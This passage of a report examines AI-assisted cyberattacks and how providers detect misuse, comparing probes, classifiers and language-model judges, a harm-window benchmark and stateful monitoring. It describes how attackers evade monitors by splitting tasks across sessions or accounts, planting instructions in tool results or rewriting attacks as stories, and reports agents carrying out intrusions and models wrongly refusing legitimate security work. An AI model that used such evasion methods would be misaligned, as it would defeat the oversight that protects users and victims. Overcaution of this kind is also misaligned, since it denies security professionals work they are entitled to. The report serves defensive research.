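A ban ends an account's record, so the study compares one group of users with a later group. The rise is therefore not evidence that individual users went on to worse misuse. Some people may have returned under new accounts and done worse things, but the published figures don't link those accounts to their old ones.

It is harder to tell whether attackers as a whole became more dangerous, because the study includes only people Anthropic caught. Suppose there were really 1,000 low-risk accounts and 500 riskier ones in each half-year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 20% of both kinds, or 200 low-risk accounts and 100 riskier ones, so 33% of the sample is riskier. In the second half, it still catches 20% of the low-risk accounts but 50% of the riskier ones. The sample then has 200 low-risk accounts and 250 riskier ones, so the riskier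 share is 56%, and the published rise would appear even though the attackers had not changed.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. But it would explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at finding riskier accounts relative to other accounts, which is a lot to achieve in a year. The researchers also point to the growth of work inside victims' networks, but better detection could also have turned up more of that work.

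The models also changed. The score includes how much the model contributed, so a newer model that helps more with the same request could raise a user's score even if the user's behavior stayed the same. Some real increase still seems likely, partly because Google found more agent-run attacks in its own investigations. But the size of the increase is very uncertain, and a rising share doesn't necessarily mean there are more attackers.

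### What predicts a high score, and whether tools matter

Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a risky account. The 54 users who asked for help with it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Part of this gap is probably built into the score, because someone already moving through a victim's network is likely to rate higher for impact. Even so, it seems useful to distinguish preparing an attack from working inside a live network, and an investigator can often do this from the record.

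Technical skill was a weak predictor of risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, to avoid comparing skill with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Skill therefore accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques had a similarly weak correlation, at 0.27, and several low-risk users had more than 30 techniques.

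Choice of interface predicted even less. Users who used only the chat site, only the API or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This seems to count against the idea that an agent's tools determine how much harm it can do, because people with an agent that runs commands should then score higher than people with a chatbot.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the result. About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, which leaves only about 166 accounts for all other patterns of use. A real difference could easily go unnoticed in groups that small. Everyone in the study had also done something bad enough to get banned, which could hide a difference too. Similarly, if we looked only at drivers who had lost their licences for dangerous driving, those with slow cars might seem as dangerous as those with fast ones, because the harmless drivers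 of slow cars would be missing.

The interface is also a poor measure of what tools a person can use. Someone with an API key can build a scaffold with far more powerful tools than Claude Code's, and someone on the chat site can copy commands into a terminal by hand. The score measures how worrying a case is, including harm that hasn't happened, so it could miss a difference in actual damage.

The finding is a good reason not to sort suspects by which product they use, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent with access to a payment service is more dangerous than one without. Guru and colleagues themselves attribute much of the difference to tools when they discuss GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese state group. It scored 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used. They think it stood out because its scaffold connected Claude Code to standard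 security-testing programs and let the agent move from one stage to the next by itself. That is plausible, but it is one case, and the researchers already knew the outcome when they looked for what made it different.

### How agent-run attacks spread

GTG-1002 had an agent run most of its attack, which was still unusual in November 2025. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting the same method in every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to criminals and lone activists.

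One of them was GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist who poisoned a victim's backups. In spring 2026 this one person used a team of sub-agents to attack European political parties, media and think-tanks, and broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations Anthropic tracked as targets. The criminals in GTG-50020 ran worker agents that probed web applications and exploited the flaws they found without supervision. Both used publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI, which come with much of the scaffold already built.

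The evidence comes from more than one company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a suspected Chinese group that used two agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework kept a lasting record of the targets' systems, which the agent used to choose its next tool.

Many separate groups now use the method. It is less clear how they came to use it, because Anthropic says its cases were unconnected. Some attackers may have read about GTG-1002 and copied it, while others evidently downloaded a public framework. Others may have thought of the method themselves once models became good enough to work through long tasks. If attackers mainly get the method from public frameworks, defenders can study those frameworks and learn to recognise their traces. But if better models are the main cause, similar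 attacks will probably appear wherever such models are available, whatever happens to any one framework.

The criminal behind the 17 extortions was already using an agent for most stages of an attack before Anthropic noticed GTG-1002, so it also seems too simple to say that spies invented the method and criminals then adopted it.

An earlier prediction of rapid spread proved wrong. In 2023 people began advertising chatbots for criminals, the best known being WormGPT, and these got a lot of attention from the press and security companies. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found long forum threads speculating about these products but no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them. People claiming to have developed one later admitted that it was just "an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get similar results with a well-known jailbreak.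 Interest declined from early 2024. This episode is a reason to look for evidence of victims, not only advertisements, and the agent-run attacks of 2026 do have victims.

### Whether attackers are doing anything new

AI companies' threat teams have given somewhat different accounts of how much has changed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new tactics or offensive capabilities. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported a new phase in which attackers were deploying malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. Google's May 2026 report adds that attackers still mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does.

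Verizon's analysis supports the more cautious view. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes its finding that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". According to jcmunera, MITRE already listed 55 pieces of malware that used the median technique in the Anthropic data. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example.

These figures are good evidence that the individual steps are old. They are weak evidence about the spread of agent-run attacks, because ATT&CK has no entry for an agent that links the steps together and decides what to do next. An attack run entirely by an agent could produce the same list of techniques as one typed by hand. This probably explains much of the apparent disagreement, since counting techniques will show little change, while looking at who carries them out may show a lot.

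OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that attackers combine AI with older tools and may use different models at different stages. A provider might therefore see somebody write malware and never learn that the same person used another company's model to run the attack.

### What people say on cybercrime forums

Hughes and colleagues studied ordinary talk among people interested in cybercrime, whereas reports from AI companies start with people who got caught. The researchers searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels for AI-related terms, found 97,895 matching threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later added material up to July 2026.

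The researchers found plenty of interest in AI but shallow adoption. People used it mainly to make more of what they already mass-produced, such as spam websites, e-books and messages for romance scams. Experienced programmers said it saved them time. Beginners often couldn't tell what was wrong with the code it gave them, and ready-made attack scripts suited them better. The researchers found almost no discussion of using agents to run the business side of cybercrime, such as managing hijacked machines or cashing out.

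From late 2024, forum members complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and lasted only a week or a few days. Many turned to open-weight models, where an old jailbreak keeps working, but these models were slower and gave worse results. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards slow large-scale misuse by beginners, even though a determined person can get around them.

In 2026, many forum members began using Claude for programming, much as legitimate software companies did. They mostly used it for generic code, and newcomers kept complaining that getting anything useful from it took expertise. Members also discussed agents more often, largely for dull administrative work and running fake accounts.

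The beginner who breached 14 companies and BabidiGhost's operator are evidence that novices can succeed. The forum study is evidence that such success wasn't common among people who posted on open forums up to July 2026. Both can be true, because a few novices can succeed while most fail. BabidiGhost's known activity came after July 2026, so the forum findings may already be a little out of date.

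Hughes and colleagues also can't see beyond open forums into invitation-only groups, and people who have found a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet about it. They reply that if agents were making a real difference, somebody would be selling tools and guides. That argument worked well for the criminal chatbots, but it is weaker for agents because people don't need to buy on a forum what they can download free from a public site.

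### How individuals move into cybercrime

Evidence about escalation has to come from following people over time, and criminological research on hacking forums comes closer to this than AI companies' reports do. Hughes and colleagues describe how people traditionally get into cybercrime: a newcomer joins a forum, tries out tools that other people made without really understanding them, and gradually learns from more experienced members. Newcomers value the company and sense of belonging as much as the technical knowledge. A jailbroken model can supply only the knowledge, so it may be a poor substitute for the social side of becoming a criminal. If so, contact with active offenders would be a more worrying sign than a jailbreak, though the study didn't test this.

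Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, tracked what individual users posted on the forum nulled.io. Their data came from a leaked database of about 3.5 million posts by nearly 300,000 people, covering January 2015 to May 2016. A language model labelled the opening post of each thread as benign, grey or crime-related. "Grey" posts might enable a crime but didn't clearly break the law.

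Of the users who started threads, 37.5% wrote at least one crime-related opening post, and the rest wrote only benign or grey ones. Only about 11% of all users started threads, so roughly 4% of forum users openly disclosed crime this way. More may have done so in comments or private messages, which the researchers didn't label.

Hoheisel and colleagues then calculated how likely a user was to go from one level to another between opening posts. Fewer than a third of users began with a crime-related post. Most stayed at the same level, and those who moved usually moved one level at a time. Many wrote one or two opening posts and then stopped. The researchers connect this with the criminologist David Matza's idea of *drift*, in which people move in and out of crime, and someone in drift may or may not offend.

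This pattern fits gradual escalation, but it could also appear if people who were already criminals didn't post about their crimes until they trusted the forum. Labelling errors could also create some of the apparent steps. The model agreed with human labels 83% of the time, and its mistakes were usually off by one level. If the mistakes were independent, two posts by a user who never changed would get different labels at least 28% of the time, and most of these false moves would look like single steps up or down. The calculation of moves also ignores everything before the current post, so it can't identify people who kept moving up over many posts.

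Most importantly, people who post about crime may not have committed any. Neither forum study follows young people from a first minor offence to a conviction, and the nulled.io data predate jailbreaks. The studies support the fairly modest conclusion that most people on the edge of cybercrime stay there or leave.

The cases from AI companies don't show whether early misuse leads to later crime. GTG-50020 had broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies before it turned to AI companies, and had demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million over one theft, so it was already committing serious crime when it first appeared in Anthropic's account. Two members of GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group, were computing undergraduates. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations, which looks more like a career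 than a progression from pranks to crime. AI companies may also find escalation hard to observe because, after banning someone for minor misuse, they can't record what that person would have done next.

### How often preparation leads to an attack

The claim about preparation has the best support. Google found criminals planning to exploit a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in a popular tool for administering computers. The flaw let an attacker who already had a password get past the second login step. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped to find and exploit it, partly because the code contained tidy, tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. Google worked with the maker to fix the flaw and may have prevented a mass attack, though nobody can be sure the attack would otherwise have happened.

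GTG-10007 both prepared attacks and attempted them. Its agents found flaws in network equipment, and the group tested exploits on copies of that equipment in a laboratory. Anthropic then saw it try to exploit the same kinds of equipment at several government organisations.

Data on stolen credentials give a rough idea of how much time a warning might allow. Security Point Break (2026) reports a Verizon finding that, among ransomware victims whose credentials had leaked beforehand, half had the leak within 95 days before the attack. Because the figure covers only victims, it doesn't show how many leaks led to no attack. Some of the victims' leaks may also have had nothing to do with the break-in.

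Anthropic's data on 832 accounts suggest that many users who prepare for an attack don't go on to attempt one where the provider can see it. Of the 574 users who developed attack capabilities with Claude, at most 54, or 9%, also attempted lateral movement. The rest may have given up, sold what they built, carried on with another tool or lost their accounts first. A provider therefore can't treat every malware request as an attack in progress or assume that people who disappear from its records have stopped.

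### Which early signs deserve attention

A sign is worth acting on, even if it isn't a strong predictor, when it leaves time to act and the burden of responding is small compared with the harm. Most password leaks, for example, may lead to no harm, but the bookkeeper can change a password in minutes, and the Verizon figure is a good reason to do it the same day.

Preparation aimed at a particular victim deserves more attention than malware alone. Someone with a working exploit and a list of organisations that run the affected software has fewer innocent explanations than someone who has only asked how the exploit works. Professional security testers also collect exploits and lists of targets, but they can usually show that they have the owner's permission.

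Another sign is a scaffold built to attack without supervision. Connecting an agent to intrusion tools is ambiguous, since defenders do it too. Saving stolen credentials and target lists so that the agent can resume the next day is much less ambiguous, and GTG-10007 did this before and during its attacks. Counting the attack techniques someone uses would miss this sign, as the GTG-1002 case illustrates.

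The clearest sign of a serious attacker is lateral movement through a network the user has no right to access, but by then the attack has started. An owner or provider who sees it should immediately treat it as a break-in.

A newly public attack framework is a warning about methods, not about any one person. Owners can test their own systems against it, which is useful even if no criminal ever uses it.

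A single jailbreak, a beginner's question about hacking or an account on a hacking forum is weak evidence of what someone will do later. Any of these might be reason to refuse a request or watch the next one more closely, but not, on present evidence, to treat the person as a future criminal.

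## Detecting misuse within one task

A provider or owner can stop a task that includes a suspicious request, even though the request is weak evidence of what the person will do next year. To do so, a monitor has to detect the misuse while the agent is working, and the scaffold has to halt before it runs the harmful tool call. Flagging as early as possible isn't always best, because the first steps of a theft may look much like ordinary bookkeeping.

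### What a monitor can read

A monitor that reads the user's request can block a harmful task before the agent does anything. But the request may look harmless because the user has split a harmful job into innocent pieces, or because the harmful instruction arrives later in an email or web page. The monitor can find those planted instructions in the tool results. It can still prevent the harm by checking each tool call before the scaffold runs it. The agent's closing message comes too late for that, and it may contain a refusal even though the agent has already completed the action.

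A monitor can also read the model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). Only someone who runs the model can see these numbers, so a firm that rents a hosted model has to rely on the text.

### Classifiers, probes and judges

A trained classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to recognise certain kinds of misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which one classifier reads the user's input and another reads the answer as the model writes it. A classifier that reads only the answer can miss a meaning that depends on the question, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested one that reads both together. People hired to break the system found about half as many serious jailbreaks per thousand attempts as with separate classifiers, but it cost 50%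 more to run.

A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It adds little computation because the model already produces that activity. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a language model did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

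Running a probe still slows the service a little. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown on Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users and no extra hardware, the service produced 4.8% less text per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

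The third option is to give a general language model a written policy and ask it to judge the transcript. A judge is easy to change, since a new rule only requires a new prompt, but it is expensive. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. Long tasks add even more to the cost if the judge rereads everything at each step. In a task with 70 messages of 300 tokens each, a judge reads 21,000 tokens if it reads each message once, but 745,500 if it rereads the whole conversation at every message. Reusing earlier computation can reduce the cost, but a judge still costs more than a probe.

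| Monitor | What it needs | Running cost | When it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Text, and labelled examples for training | Moderate | Before the answer starts or partway through |
| Probe | Internal activity, labelled examples, and new training for each model | Very low | While the model reads the request or writes its answer |
| Language model as judge | Text and a written policy | High | Before a tool call runs, if the scaffold waits for the verdict |

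The boundary between classifiers and judges isn't sharp. Anthropic uses "classifiers" for both specially trained Claude models and ones it has only prompted.

Whether a monitor can block depends on how the owner connects it. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software for running probes either inline, where they can abort the model's answer, or asynchronously, where they only observe. The owner also has to decide what happens if the monitor crashes or takes too long. The bookkeeper might let her agent keep searching the mailbox without a working monitor, but she would probably want it to stop making payments.

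Comparisons of accuracy depend heavily on what the researchers count. Alfano and colleagues divided sessions into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. With both monitors set to flag at most 5% of the benign sessions in a separate set, their probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a judge running on the language model Kimi K3. But the probe flagged 94.1% of the harmful sessions and the judge 92.6%, so the two were almost equal for someone who only needs to know which sessions to stop. The probe was mainly better at locating the harm within a session. It also had the advantage of training on more than a million labelled chunks, while the judge had only a prompt.

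### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues propose a way to judge whether a monitor flags misuse at the right time. Their *harm window* opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes at the tool call that achieves the attacker's overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

One of their transcripts has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. A user asks an agent, one small request at a time, to steal a company's financial information. The agent drafts a deceptive email to employees at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It receives passwords and uses one to log in as an employee. It announces at message 67 that it will email the financial summary to the attacker, and does so at message 68. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68.

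| First flag | Timing | What a block could still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | Early | Everything, but the agent has only said it will look up the company's employee portal |
| Message 14 | Early | Everything; the deceptive email is still a draft |
| Message 25 | Timely | The deceptive emails and all that follows |
| Message 67 | Timely | Only the final theft; the passwords are already gone |
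| Message 71 | Late | Nothing |

The scoring is rather crude. Flags at 25 and 67 earn the same credit, although the second lets the agent steal passwords and break into an account first. A flag at 14 earns nothing because the benchmark counts it as early, but an early flag isn't necessarily wrong. Most owners would prefer it to one at 67, and a draft email that tricks employees into giving up their passwords is already good evidence of misuse.

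### How the monitors did

Pramod and colleagues' benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts and covers two threats. In 1,164 transcripts, a user splits a harmful task into parts and the agent carries them out. In another 1,881, the agent obeys instructions planted in a tool result. Most of the rest are benign or show the agent refusing. The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups, mostly language models with different prompts.

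They first measured how well each monitor separated harmful transcripts from benign ones, using AUC. This is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1.

The best monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on planted instructions. A monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation scored 0.96 on split tasks but only 0.52 on planted instructions. When the researchers showed the same model the same conversation but asked about the agent's current action, its score on planted instructions rose to 0.985.

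The benign transcripts in this part of the benchmark also contain planted instructions, which the agent ignores. A monitor that reacts to the malicious text therefore can't distinguish an agent that obeyed from one that didn't. With Gemma 4, the main model in the tests, the content monitor couldn't flag anything without also flagging at least 63% of the benign transcripts.

AUC doesn't measure when a monitor raises a flag. Pramod and colleagues therefore also counted how often the first flag fell inside the harm window, while allowing false alarms on at most 10% of benign transcripts. On split tasks, the best set-up with Gemma 4 raised its first flag inside the window in only 50% of harmful transcripts, although it could flag 93% of them at some point. The content monitor flagged 96% at some point but only 17% inside the window. With Qwen3.6 instead of Gemma 4, the best result inside the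 window was 54%.

Even these figures are inflated, because the researchers chose each monitor's threshold using the test data. When they used separate data to choose it, the share of timely flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average with Gemma 4.

Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. Many came during preparation, such as drafting an email, and only one in a sample of 21 came before anything harmful had appeared. The low scores therefore understate how useful the monitors are to an owner who just wants to prevent a loss.

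Transcripts where the agent refuses are better evidence that early flagging has a drawback. The researchers took harmful conversations, cut them at the point where the agent would first have committed to harm and added a refusal. With most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these. A provider that blocked every flagged conversation would interrupt many in which the agent had already refused, though it might still want a record of the user's request.

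The window had a median length of 10 messages for split tasks but only 2 for planted instructions, the message in which the agent decides to comply and the tool call that follows. An agent can produce both within seconds, so alerting a person or running a monitor every few messages would usually be too slow. The monitor has to check each risky tool call before it runs. Monitors that do this can work well. The best one, running on Qwen3.6, raised its first flag inside the window in 96% of the harmful transcripts.

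Alfano and colleagues found that late flags were more of a problem. In 2,828 harmful sessions, their probe's first flag came before the first harmful chunk in 10%, during it in 56% and after it in 28%. The probe never flagged the other 6%. A flag after the first harmful chunk may still come in time to prevent the worst of the damage, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the harm-window scores.

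The harm-window benchmark is also artificial. One model generated the agents' messages and most of the tool results, and a language model marked where harm began in the split tasks. When a model from another company marked 40 of the same transcripts, it chose exactly the same message in 27. The benchmark doesn't test attackers who try to get past a monitor.

Technical faults can ruin a monitor without anyone noticing. In one of the Oxford team's trials, a judge's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.50 because it used up its word limit on reasoning before giving a score. Owners can look for this by checking whether a monitor keeps giving the same few scores.

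### Why most alarms are false

The earlier example with 10,000 tasks showed that a 10% false-positive rate would overwhelm reviewers, but the monitors in the benchmark had trouble meeting stricter limits. At a 2% limit, five of the six main combinations of monitor and threat with Gemma 4 had no usable setting.

Suppose a service runs a million tasks and 100 of them are misuse. Its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which is about what Alfano and colleagues' probe achieved at its stricter setting. The monitor would flag 80 of the misuses and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate tasks. Only one flag in 126 would be correct, and reviewing all 10,079 flags at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

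The service could run a second, more expensive check on the flagged tasks. If that check has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it keeps 72 of the 80 real cases and about 100 of the false alarms. Reviewers could then review the remaining flags in about 14 hours. However, the second check would miss eight real cases, bringing the total missed to 28.

| | Real misuse flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
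|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| With a second check, if its errors are independent | 72 | About 100 | 42% |
| With a second check that wrongly flags 14% of the legitimate tasks it receives | 72 | About 1,400 | 5% |

The improvement to 42% assumes that the two checks make independent errors, which is optimistic. A legitimate task that one monitor wrongly flags is likely to be hard for another to classify, because it probably resembles an attack. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests but 14% of legitimate security questions. If the first check's false alarms were mostly security work, the last row of the table would be more accurate.

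Using two different kinds of monitor may help detect misuse. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more jailbreaks than either did alone. They measured agreement on jailbreak attempts, so this result is better evidence about whether monitors miss the same attempts than about whether they raise the same false alarms.

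### What providers run live

Anthropic built a two-stage system of this kind to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe reads every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a trained classifier, and the system combines their scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the system uses about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run their earlier classifier on every exchange. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious jailbreak, which failed on at least one of the eight test questions.

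That is a strong result, but it concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people have an everyday reason to ask about. It is also a rate per query, and an agent may query its model hundreds of times in one task. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a legitimate task with 200 queries would have about a 10% chance of at least one. The true figure should be lower because false alarms probably cluster in certain tasks, but an owner should still ask for a false-positive rate per task.

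Google uses probes in its public Gemini service to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues tested a two-stage design that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining requests to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, about 8% of requests went to the second stage. The combination made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error overlapped, and it cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash on every request.

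The probe on its own still missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Older designs handled long inputs, which are common in agent tasks, very badly. A simple probe missed 99% of harmful requests buried in very long prompts, while the researchers' chosen design missed 3%. These tests covered only what users sent to the model, not what an agent then did.

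Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on recorded attacks by an automated attacker. Of all the attempts, 8.27% succeeded, but only 0.56% both succeeded and went unflagged by the probe. However, the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe, and the probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

Anthropic also blocks individual requests for cyber misuse as they arrive. Guru and colleagues give ransomware development and mass data theft as examples of what it blocks on its most capable models. They report that the company expanded its classifiers and probes after their study of banned accounts and is working on ways to detect agents that carry out many steps of an attack by themselves.

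The rules for Claude Fable 5 show where Anthropic tries to draw the line. They divide cyber work into four categories:

- Prohibited use, such as writing malware or sabotaging a power system, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or testing a client's defences by breaking in. The classifiers block this too, because they can't tell who has permission.
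- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign use, such as fixing known flaws or reading security logs.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests that are close to harmful ones, and calls this a "safety margin". It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

These classifiers do not cover fraud, scams or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some other kinds of harm. If a forged invoice led the bookkeeper's agent to pay a thief, a cyber classifier would not be expected to flag the payment. The published evidence on live monitoring is mostly about hacking and weapons, with little on how well providers detect bad payments.

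Providers can send a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, so that a legitimate user still gets an answer. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes safeguards that do this for some requests. This approach prevents harm only if the weaker model can't do the harmful task, which is doubtful for many attacks, since agents have broken into hundreds of servers using flaws that were already public.

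### Wrongly blocked security work

Security professionals began reporting false alarms soon after Anthropic introduced its live cyber blocks in April 2026. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a blocked question about configuration options in Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. AppSec Santa (2026) reported that Claude Code refused to help analyse a worm that was targeting Claude Code.

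These accounts don't show how common the problem is. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions at its looser setting and 0.09% at the stricter one, so most programmers would rarely notice it. Security workers would encounter it more often. Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate security questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding requests.

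A false alarm can do more harm in the middle of an agent's task than in a chat. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that once a conversation contained something Claude flagged as a violation, even a simple follow-up could trigger a block, and researchers had to restart the session. If a monitor stops the bookkeeper's payment agent after it has paid the roofer but before it has recorded the payment, a new session might pay him twice. After a block, she should therefore get a list of the actions the agent has already completed.

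Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program reduces blocks for approved security professionals. It has three levels of access, and individuals can get only one of them. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, which is too slow for someone responding to a break-in that day. An earlier version of the help page said that Anthropic would not lift its blocks on prohibited uses through an ordinary application.

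Verified accounts are also more attractive to thieves, because anyone who steals one faces weaker blocks. Anthropic members with "Defense Access" must replace their API keys with phishing-resistant logins by 15 December 2026. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

### Privacy

A monitor that reads an agent's tool results also reads the owner's email, including messages from people who never agreed to be monitored. Most owners would probably mind a person reading their email more than they would mind a program doing so. Anthropic's verification program requires the company to retain data and, by default, allows people to review automated flags. Some organisations with an existing exemption can take part without retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

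False alarms waste reviewers' time and make the loss of privacy much worse, because reviewers read innocent users' tasks. In the example with a million tasks, reviewers who relied on the first check alone would read 9,999 legitimate tasks to find 80 misuses. With an independent second check, they would read about 100 legitimate tasks.

A probe can score a task without anyone storing the text, but a reviewer needs to read the text to check whether an alarm was right. A provider that keeps no records can block a tool call while the task is running but can't later compare that task with what the same user did the week before.

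## Detecting misuse spread over many sessions and accounts

A harmful job can be split into parts that each look innocent, so providers need to compare a task with earlier ones. If someone asks for the parts in separate sessions or from separate accounts, the answers become harmful only when that person combines them. A monitor that reads one session at a time can't detect this, however accurate it is, because no single session contains enough evidence. *Stateful monitoring* is meant to fill this gap by keeping evidence from earlier sessions or other accounts and using it to judge new activity.

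Refusals do little to stop misuse that is spread over many sessions. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, sent eight models the innocent-looking parts of 600 harmful requests, and the models answered about 90% of the parts without any refusal. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine models on two harmful tasks. The models produced at least half of what an attacker would need in 18.7% of runs when the whole task came in one message, 26% when it was spread over one conversation and 37.4% when it was split across separate sessions. Separate sessions made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and two tasks are too few to rank the models.

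### Grouping similar activity from different users

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built an attack of this kind and a monitor to catch it. In the attack, one model supervised several agents, each of which had only part of the task. A fairly weak open-weight model solved none of ten hard security exercises by itself, but solved 37% to 40% of them when it could delegate to GPT-5.2 agents. An ordinary monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

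Their stateful monitor, published in May 2026, handles each new request as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar vectors.
3. The software compares the vector with the centre of each existing cluster, which is a group of similar activity from any number of users. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is close enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
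4. The cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious entries, without duplicates, and the software adds up the highest scores.
5. If the total passes a threshold and enough of the entries are suspicious in themselves, a language model judges the new request together with the worst entries from the cluster. The judge also sees any request that scores high by itself but not high enough for an outright refusal.
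6. The judge allows or refuses the request.

Suppose the ordinary monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.8, and a cluster of requests goes to the judge when its five highest scores total more than 2 (the numbers are invented). Five accounts each send a request that scores 0.45. The monitor wouldn't refuse any of these requests individually, but together they score 2.25, so the judge reviews them.

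The clusters make this fast enough for live use. If a service had a million earlier transcripts in 5,000 clusters, the software would compare each new request with only the 5,000 cluster centres. The judge is the slow part, but few requests reach it, so the delay for about 99% of requests was close to that of an ordinary monitor.

The judge's instructions give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within a single session. They describe the suspicion scores as "hints, not proof" and warn that the policy can block legitimate defensive security work.

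### How many campaigns the monitor caught

Brown and colleagues mixed their attacks into ordinary traffic from coding and web tasks, with either ten or a hundred benign conversations for every harmful one. They counted a benign conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

| Benign traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
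| 10 times | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times, looser setting | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times, looser setting | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor did better at both traffic levels. The clearest gain is in the last two rows, where it caught the same share of campaigns with less than half as many false alarms. It also flagged attacks sooner, after 25.4 harmful steps instead of 37.2 on the researchers' measure of time to detection, though many attacks can still do damage within 25 steps.

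The recall figures count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. This is a generous measure, because the attacker keeps all the answers received before the refusal.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as benign traffic becomes very large. Their table doesn't show this clearly, because the false-positive rates differ between the two traffic levels, but there is good reason to expect it. Suppose eight parts of an attack land in one cluster, and 2% of the innocent requests in that cluster look equally suspicious. That is two requests if the cluster has 100 innocent ones, but 200 if it has 10,000, and a judge that reads the 20 most suspicious entries would then see fewer than one part of the attack on average. The provider would also have to raise the threshold to keep false alarms down. Real services probably have far more than a hundred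 benign conversations for each harmful one, so a large provider would probably get worse results than those published.

### Repeated jailbreak attempts

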